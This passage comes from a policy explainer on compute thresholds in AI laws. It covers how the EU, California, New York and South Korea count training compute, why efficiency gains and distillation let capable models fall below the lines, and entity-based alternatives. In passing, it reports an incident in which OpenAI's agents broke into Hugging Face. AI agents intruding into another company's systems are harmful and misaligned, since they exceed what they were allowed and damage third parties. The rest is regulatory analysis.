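This is about a third of the EU's threshold. The calculation counts only the parameters each token uses, because the others require no computation for that token. Counting all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold. Both models are old, but their developers published the numbers needed for the calculation, which developers of leading models rarely do.

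A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA A100s. At 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 operations. Developers may use either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

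### Where the numbers came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold into US policy in October 2023. Developers of models above it had to notify the federal government, share safety test results and report how they protected the model from theft. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These specialised models need far less computation and might help someone design a pathogen. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

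EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, when outside estimates put only a few models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, above that level. The American figure was higher than any known model had reached. As late as June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Senate Bill 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), described the models the bill would cover as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Neither EU negotiators nor American officials had evidence that models become dangerous at the level they chose. Heim and Koessler acknowledge "high uncertainty" about how much risk comes with a given amount of compute.

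The EU's lower threshold, 10^23, has the clearest derivation. The Commission uses it to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. General-purpose status brings duties to document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. The Act's preamble treats a model with at least a billion parameters and a large training set as general. The Commission estimated that training eight models of roughly this size took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison, notes that the consultation draft had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several smaller examples were academic or non-profit research models, which did not represent the models it wanted to cover.

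The Commission treats its 10^23 threshold only as an indication that a model is general-purpose, not that it is dangerous. The threshold is unrelated to the American one for biological models. To meet the Commission's criteria, a model must also generate language, or turn text into images or video. A speech transcriber trained with 10^24 operations meets both criteria, but it isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe.

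Later US drafters mostly kept the threshold of 10^26 operations set by Executive Order 14110. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to that order. California's SB 1047 combined the same threshold with a condition that the computing cost more than $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26 operations but imposes much lighter duties.

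New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two conditions as SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act drops the cost condition and adopts California's definition of a frontier model. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* finds that the two laws have the same scope, except that New York requires a connection with the state and exempts academic research at universities.

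South Korea's government also took the American 10^26 threshold into account when it wrote the decree for its AI Basic Act. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that compute alone is not enough there, because a model must meet every criterion on a list, including one for state-of-the-art technology.

| Law or proposal | Compute line | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
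|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notice to the government, safety-test results, security reports | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
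| European Commission guidelines | 10^23, plus type of output | Indication that a model is general-purpose | Non-binding, published July 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | 10^26 and $100 million; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, risk assessment, later audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework from large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
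| New York RAISE Act, first version | 10^26 and $100 million; separate test for distilled models | Safety protocol, safeguards, incident reports | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | 10^26 | Whistleblower protections | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26, plus other criteria | Safety and incident-response duties | In force since 22 January 2026 |

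South Korea is not yet enforcing its rules in full. Yoo (2026) reported that the government would hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year. In the US, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois, like California and New York, has enacted an oversight law for frontier models. A draft federal law from June 2026 would largely adopt the states' definition of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

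Most of these numbers can change, some more easily than others. The Commission can adjust the EU's 10^25 threshold by delegated act. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can change them. SB 1047 would have let a state regulator reset its compute thresholds from 2027.

### What each law counts

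A modern model goes through several stages of training. *Pre-training* is the long first run on a huge body of data that gives the model its general abilities. *Fine-tuning* adjusts it with a smaller set of examples, and in *reinforcement learning* it improves by attempting tasks and having its attempts scored. Developers also train models on *synthetic data*, which another model has generated.

The EU has the most detailed rule for counting compute toward its threshold of 10^25. The Commission generally expects developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and synthetic data that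 anyone can download.

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has a shorter rule, under which the compute total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. Neither mentions synthetic data. A developer could argue that the compute used to produce it doesn't count because generating text is not training, and a regulator could reply that "include" does not mean "include only".

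Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be a heavy burden. They also argue that fine-tuning adds little compute. It usually added only about 1% to the total, and the largest share they knew of for a general model was about 14%. This last argument has weakened since 2024, because developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler accept that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but they would detect these gains by testing the model.

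#### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies build on models that other companies trained. In the EU, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations. If the original model has systemic risk, a company that exceeds the one-third threshold owes the full set of duties for that class. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

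A company that doesn't know how much compute the original model took, and can't estimate it, must substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. If the original took 10^26 operations, a company that knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 on its modification, ten times as much as a company that doesn't. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, though the developer may not answer.

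SB 1047 set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, but SB 53 has no equivalent. SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a start-up that uses 10^24 operations to adapt another company's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer.

#### Distillation and the clause New York dropped

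*Distillation* means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far fewer operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature first passed, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if its own computing cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the main threshold.

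The clause covered less than it seemed to, because duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A leading laboratory that distilled its own flagship model into a cheaper product would have been covered, but a rival that spent $6 million copying the flagship from its outputs would have had no duties, even though it had made a frontier model.

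Neither the amended act nor SB 53 has a distillation clause. The EU counts the compute a teacher model uses to produce private training data but expressly excludes the compute used to train the teacher. This exclusion avoids counting the same operations again for every model distilled from that teacher, but it also means that a distilled model's total can greatly understate the computation behind its abilities.

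### One pipeline under three counting rules

In an example with invented figures, a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, then fine-tunes it and applies reinforcement learning. A larger teacher model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of private synthetic data, of which the company keeps a tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the teacher is not being trained, so the full trillion tokens take 8 × 10^23 operations.

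| Step | Operations | Pre-training only | California and New York wording | EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^24 | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Writing the synthetic data | 0.8 × 10^24 | Does not count | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | 2 × 10^24 | Does not count | Not mentioned | Does not count |
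| Training the teacher | 40 × 10^24 | Does not count | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| **Total of the steps that count** | | **8.4 × 10^24** | **9.6 × 10^24** | **1.04 × 10^25** |

Only the EU's rule puts the model above 10^25, because the Commission counts discarded samples. If the company could count just the tenth of the samples it kept, the total would be about 9.7 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk would not apply. Counting every row would give 5.2 × 10^25, about five times the threshold.

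If every step were ten times larger, the same question would arise at California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer's total would be 9.6 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.04 × 10^26 with it, and the statute doesn't make clear which total counts.

The 30% margin also matters here, because before training the company might honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 for the EU total when the true figure is within that margin but above the threshold. The Commission therefore requires developers to monitor their compute use during training and notify it if the total passes the threshold. An error of this size would make no difference for a model at 3 × 10^25.

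### Who checks the figure?

Developers supply these figures. In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must report its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. SB 53 does not require a frontier developer to include its compute total in its published transparency report. A developer whose own estimate falls just below the threshold generally has no duty to report its total in the EU or California, so the self-classification problem from New York's hiring law can recur.

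*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked US order came with an independent technical way to verify the numbers. Cloud companies could help, because their billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as possible today, but it would miss developers that own their data centres and be incomplete for those that spread their work across several providers.

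Billing records also can't fully settle a dispute about counting. They may show that 5,000 chips ran for a month, but not whether the chips were training the released model or running a failed experiment, and in the EU only the first would count. An inspector would need the developer's own logs to tell the difference. Outside records are therefore more useful for catching a large lie than for deciding a borderline case.

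### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps: more compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk. They don't claim that compute measures risk, and the relationship at each step is imperfect. A model can improve suddenly at one task and get worse at another, and the harm it causes depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. If each step had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

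A correlation of that size is too weak to justify banning a model, but it may be good enough for deciding which models to examine. Heim and Koessler therefore match the cost of a duty to the reliability of its trigger. They would use compute to trigger notification and testing, then use the test results to decide whether to require expensive safeguards. They would allow a few precautions from the start, such as security against theft, if the developer can drop those that prove unnecessary.

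Other laws also use thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks. A failure on a platform that large would reach many people, even though the platform isn't necessarily harmful. US environmental regulators use the concentration of a contaminant to decide whether a site needs a full ecological assessment.

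The filter is also meant for only some kinds of harm. Heim and Koessler would regulate hiring discrimination mainly through rules on how people use AI, and copyright through rules for all general-purpose models, since neither problem depends on how much compute went into the model.

The EU Act follows this design fairly closely because its 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can submit evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can then release the developer from the extra duties. The developer has the burden of proof, must comply while it waits for a decision, and cannot use safeguards it has added to support its case. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold by designating it.

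In California, by contrast, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model however weak it turns out to be. Its developer must provide little more than a transparency report and incident reports unless the developer's revenue is above $500 million. A developer above that line must also set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess its models against them and publish its approach, but no state official has to test the model or approve the result. Crossing the compute threshold therefore mainly gives the public and the state more information about a model, and the developer still decides how dangerous it is.

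## Do compute thresholds still pick out the most capable models?

Compute thresholds now miss some of the most capable models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A model below that figure is not a frontier model under California or New York law, however capable it is. A lower threshold would cover more of these models but also a growing number of ordinary ones, and critics of a draft federal bill argue that start-ups would bear the cost.

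### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, even if it set no limit on the pace of its own research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

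The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

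He also blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving out an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold.

Anthropic has little reason to invent a disclosure that gives competitors information about its costs and strengthens the case for regulating it. But it did not publish a figure for each model, so we can't tell from "most" which ones were below California's threshold. 机器之心 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's own capability index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration. The threshold has failed badly if it leaves out Fable 5.2, but less so if it leaves out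 only models from early in the year that Anthropic has since surpassed.

Vladimir Nesov favours the milder reading. Replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, he points out that the wording is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26. He guesses that several older Opus models used less.

Anthropic also did not explain its accounting method. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the totals include post-training, meaning everything after the long first training run. Whether they also include compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the EU counts, could matter for a model just under the threshold. The accounting method would make no difference for models well below it.

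The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover any of these models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In California, Anthropic is a frontier developer if at least one of its models crosses 10^26. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. A company could therefore be covered by the law without having to publish a report for one of its best models, if that model is below the threshold.

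Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in March 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a passage Willison quotes. It added that future models would be much bigger. Most of the 2026 models may well be bigger, but they did not reach the 10^26 threshold.

### Why the same ability takes fewer operations

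Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, through better training methods, model designs and data. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability after *t* years is

**C(t) = C(0) / 6^t**

If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in a little over 15 months (6^t = 10 gives t ≈ 1.29 years). Suppose a model took 10^26 operations to train in September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53. By December 2026, a developer could match it with about 1.2 × 10^25. If the compute needed falls only threefold a year, a tenfold drop takes about 25 months.

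Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, argued in an October 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind that the training process itself is changing in ways that a single total of operations captures poorly. If efficiency in pre-training were the only change, Epoch AI argued, lawmakers could just update the threshold from time to time. The techniques below overlap with the sixfold estimate because a benchmark score reflects all of them, so multiplying their effects together would be wrong.

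#### Reasoning training

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Since then, developers have put more compute into *reasoning training*, a kind of post-training that uses methods such as reinforcement learning to make a model better at working through problems step by step. The same amount of compute can improve a model far more when used for reasoning training than for further pre-training.

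Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems, though part of the gain came from running o1 for longer on each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero similarly rose from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

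Kaplan's article has more evidence. It compares capability with *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reasoning training, where lower is better. These are the figures for four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 gives them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
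| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5 but not o3, which is clearly the more capable model. Loss and compute are different measures, but a compute threshold has much the same weakness when pre-training makes up most of the total compute.

This gap may partly close by itself in California and New York, because their laws count compute used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. A model with 5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and a tenth as much reasoning training has a total of 5.5 × 10^25. A successor with the same pre-training and ten times the reasoning training would reach 10^26. Growth that fast can't last long, though, because developers have a limited number of chips.

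#### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", can put a capable model far below the thresholds. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the compute. At that ratio, the student of a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would need 9 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. DistilBERT is a small language model from 2019, so the same ratio shouldn't be expected for a frontier model. But distillation is common. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of the much larger Behemoth.

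For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. Kimi K2 is a Chinese model whose developers used models to create whole practice exercises, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Compute used for *reward models*, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, can also shape what that model learns without being included in its compute total.

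Counting all of this computation would help with private synthetic data and reward models, because the developer training the model pays for it. It would help less with distillation. If a student model's total included all of its teacher's training compute, a tiny model that learned to summarise emails from a frontier model would count as a frontier model too.

#### Compute and tools added at use

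A finished model can become more useful without further training if a developer lets it think for longer, gives it a web browser or connects it to software for writing and running code. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, a coding assistant that gives a Claude model access to outside tools, and shows that OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools than without them. Adding tools doesn't change the amount of compute used to train the model. A company that builds such a product around someone else's model may not know that amount, and even if it did, a regulator couldn't use the figure to judge what the tools had added.

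### Hooker's critique and the later evidence

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, anticipated much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones and argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. She thought the thresholds of the time were likely to fail.

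The evidence since then mostly supports her. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. The speedup began around the time reasoning models arrived and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence because it concerns leading models and comes from the company that trained them.

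But compute still matters. The October 2025 article with Google DeepMind predicted that the most advanced capabilities would keep appearing where developers spend the most on compute. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that prediction for the size of a single training run, but not for a company's total spending on compute, most of which may go on experiments and data that never count towards any one model.

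### How many models cross each line

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Some older explainers still say that no model has passed that line, which is out of date. More models have passed it since Grok-3, and two forecasts from early 2025 suggest how high the number could go.

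Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI used a similar approach but started from investment in the largest training run.

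| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Estimates cited by Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI's forecast |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning's forecast |
| Start of 2030 | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI's forecast |

The ranges are 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning and low and high scenarios for Epoch AI. Both forecasts use a database of notable models that omits many smaller and lesser-known ones, so the counts for 10^25 are probably too low. Epoch AI also counts a model and its post-trained variants as one model, though a law might count them separately.

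For 10^26, the forecasts may instead be too high. Developers seldom publish their compute, so the database relies heavily on outside estimates, and McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's. If they have also overestimated other companies' compute, fewer models are above 10^26 than the forecasts imply.

Whether a threshold that covers many models is over-inclusive depends on what one thinks makes a model dangerous. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a developer using the best methods of December 2028 could get from 10^25 operations what takes 3.6 × 10^26 in December 2026. That model would look ordinary beside the leading models of its day, but if it could help a novice make a pathogen, it could do so no matter how many better models existed. People who worry about fixed dangers like this will want the law to cover it, while those who expect vaccines,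 software patches and other defences to improve along with the models will see much less reason to do so.

### Is 10^25 too low?

A draft safety bill written by Anthropic, which was circulating in Congress in October 2026, would use the lower figure and treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that leading models are at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the bill's threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He thinks well-funded laboratories would absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller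 rivals.

A simple calculation supports his last point. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $500,000 in compliance costs would add 7% to the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations, but less than 0.1% to one of 10^27.

"Most of Silicon Valley" looks exaggerated for the next few years. Kumar and Manning's upper figure is 306 models worldwide by the end of 2028, and large laboratories will have trained many of them. A start-up that builds an app on another company's model would not be covered unless the law attributed the original developer's compute to the start-up. Anthropic's public recommendation also applies only to large developers. Whether the bill would protect small companies in practice depends on how it defines a large company.

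#### How both figures can be right

Sacks's figure of 10^27 is compatible, for several reasons, with Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than a tenth of that compute, although the two seem hard to reconcile.

The disclosure covers most Claude models, not all of them, and Sacks was describing the leaders. An estimate posted with *My picture of the present in AI* on LessWrong also puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27. It assumes 200,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their top speed:

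(2 × 10^5 chips) × (2 × 10^15 operations a second) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27

This is a calculation of what a company with that many chips could do, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic did. Other developers may also use more compute than Anthropic for a model of similar ability. McCandlish believes they do, though he has no access to their figures.

The calculation also assumes 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as more precise 16-bit numbers. In 16-bit format, the same chips running for the same time would perform about 6 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing between formats, so two companies with identical hardware and schedules can report totals that differ by a factor of two.

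If Sacks is right, the largest models were trained with 100 times as much compute as the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But some other models that advanced the frontier in 2026 may have used less than ten times as much. A legislator worried about dangerous capabilities needs to know how the threshold compares with the smallest training run that can produce them, and Sacks compares it only with the largest run.

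### Testing the repairs

#### A lower line

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover every Claude model between the two figures. The change is simple, and developers could still work out before training whether the law applies to them. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the lower threshold would help for only about 15 months, after which a developer could get the same ability from a tenth of the compute. A distilled model could fall below the new threshold sooner.

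The lower threshold also covers older models that nobody now considers advanced, such as Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024. Covering them matters much more if the law requires an outside audit than if it requires only a short report. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for keeping SB 53's scope narrow, but it too says the law's value depends on the state keeping its definition of "frontier" up to date.

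California may come to rely less on compute thresholds. In November, a state review recommended baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to act on these recommendations.

#### A line relative to the largest run

A legislature could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The count stays level because the threshold rises as training runs grow. This would spare a regulator hundreds of filings and largely meet Sacks's objection.

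It would do nothing about the models Anthropic described. If the largest run took 10^27 operations, a tenth of that is 10^26, exactly where California's threshold already stands. The gap would then widen. Epoch AI's central forecast has the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold. Starting from 10^26, the two lines separate quickly:

| Time from now | Line that keeps covering the same ability | Line that keeps pace with the largest run |
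|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^27 |

After two years, the compute threshold needed to keep covering today's dangerous abilities and the one needed to keep the list of covered models short differ by a factor of more than 700, so no single threshold can do both.

A relative threshold is also hard to apply, because a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest training run, which they usually keep secret. One company's record-breaking run could release all the others from their duties. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, when the department reviews the state's definitions each year, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A relative threshold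 does poorly on all of these criteria. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing a fixed figure once a year, but it would first need the companies' compute figures.

#### Compute combined with another condition

A second condition can narrow or widen a law's coverage, depending on whether the law joins it to compute with "and" or "or". Requiring high compute *and* high revenue, roughly as Anthropic recommends for large developers, exempts small companies that a low compute threshold would otherwise cover, but it can't bring in a model that the compute test missed. A law can bring in such models by covering any that have high compute *or* do well on tests of dangerous capabilities, as the European Commission can by designating models below 10^25 FLOP. This approach still covers every harmless model above the compute threshold.

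The next table applies the repairs to four invented models, assuming that the largest training run to date took 10^27 operations. An ideal trigger would cover the three capable models and exclude the start-up's ordinary model.

| Model | 10^26 | 10^25 | A tenth of the largest run | 10^25 and a large developer | 10^25 or strong test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory's biggest model, 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
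| Large laboratory's efficient model, 6 × 10^25, nearly as capable | Missed | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up's ordinary model, 2 × 10^25 | Left out | Covered needlessly | Left out | Left out | Covered needlessly |
| Start-up's distilled model, 9 × 10^24, nearly as capable | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |

None of the five triggers classifies all four cases correctly. A threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers makes one error, and a company can apply it before training. It misses the distilled model, the case most likely to become common as methods improve. The version with test results also makes one error, a needless filing by a start-up, but that would do far less harm than overlooking a dangerous model. However, this version requires somebody to test models below the threshold. If only the developer can do that, a start-up that doesn't run the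 tests will have no strong results to report.

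## Is it better to regulate the company than the model?

Anthropic's December disclosure suggests that a developer can stay at the frontier with models trained using fewer than 10^26 operations. But it can hardly do so without spending a great deal of money. Some legal scholars and legislators therefore favour an *entity-based* trigger, which depends on a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. The laws in California and New York are only partly entity-based, because they consider a company's revenue only after one of its models has crossed the compute threshold. Revenue is also a poor guide to a laboratory funded by investors.

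### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that much of the danger at the frontier does not come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Duties that apply only to models would not address either failure. Models can also be more dangerous together. A capable autonomous agent might lack information about making pathogens that a weaker model at the same company could supply.

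Supporters of regulating the company compare AI developers to banks. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer likewise keeps changing its models and has to keep defending them against new attacks. US regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a pill riskier after it leaves the factory. The bank comparison works best for a developer that runs its models on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is closer to a drug company, since it can no longer change or monitor the copies.

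Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Under SB 53, a developer that adjusts its product every week must judge which changes are substantial enough to require a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies could instead report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any of their models, with separate reports on major decisions in between. These reports would also cover efficient models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

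Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research towards broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect legislators to update a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

#### Can a company avoid it?

A developer can avoid a compute threshold by stopping a training run just short of it, or by moving work into stages that the law doesn't count. It could avoid a spending test by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with companies that split themselves up. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil", which means holding owners responsible for a company they use to avoid liability, and banking regulators treat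 companies under common control as one. With so few firms at the frontier, an attempt to hide a billion-dollar research programme would also be conspicuous.

The reply is convincing for the leading laboratories, whose investors and auditors already examine their budgets, but some accounting disputes would remain. Suppose a company pays $2 billion for a data centre that both trains models and serves customers. Its development spending is $900 million if it assigns 45% of the cost to training, and $1.1 billion if it assigns 55%. Few companies, though, will be close enough to the threshold for this to matter.

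#### What happens when dangerous models become cheap?

Under-inclusion is a more serious problem. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year and chip prices stay the same, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $17 million to match next year and $2.8 million the year after. A small company could then match a model that only a very large company can afford today, while staying below every spending threshold in this section.

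Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate serious risks from systems behind the frontier. In their view, strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They would put more effort into protecting critical infrastructure. They still want special rules for the largest developers, because new kinds of danger will probably appear first at those companies. That is a good reason to watch those companies closely, but regulating them does little once a dangerous ability has spread.

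### The money tests in current laws and bills

#### California and New York

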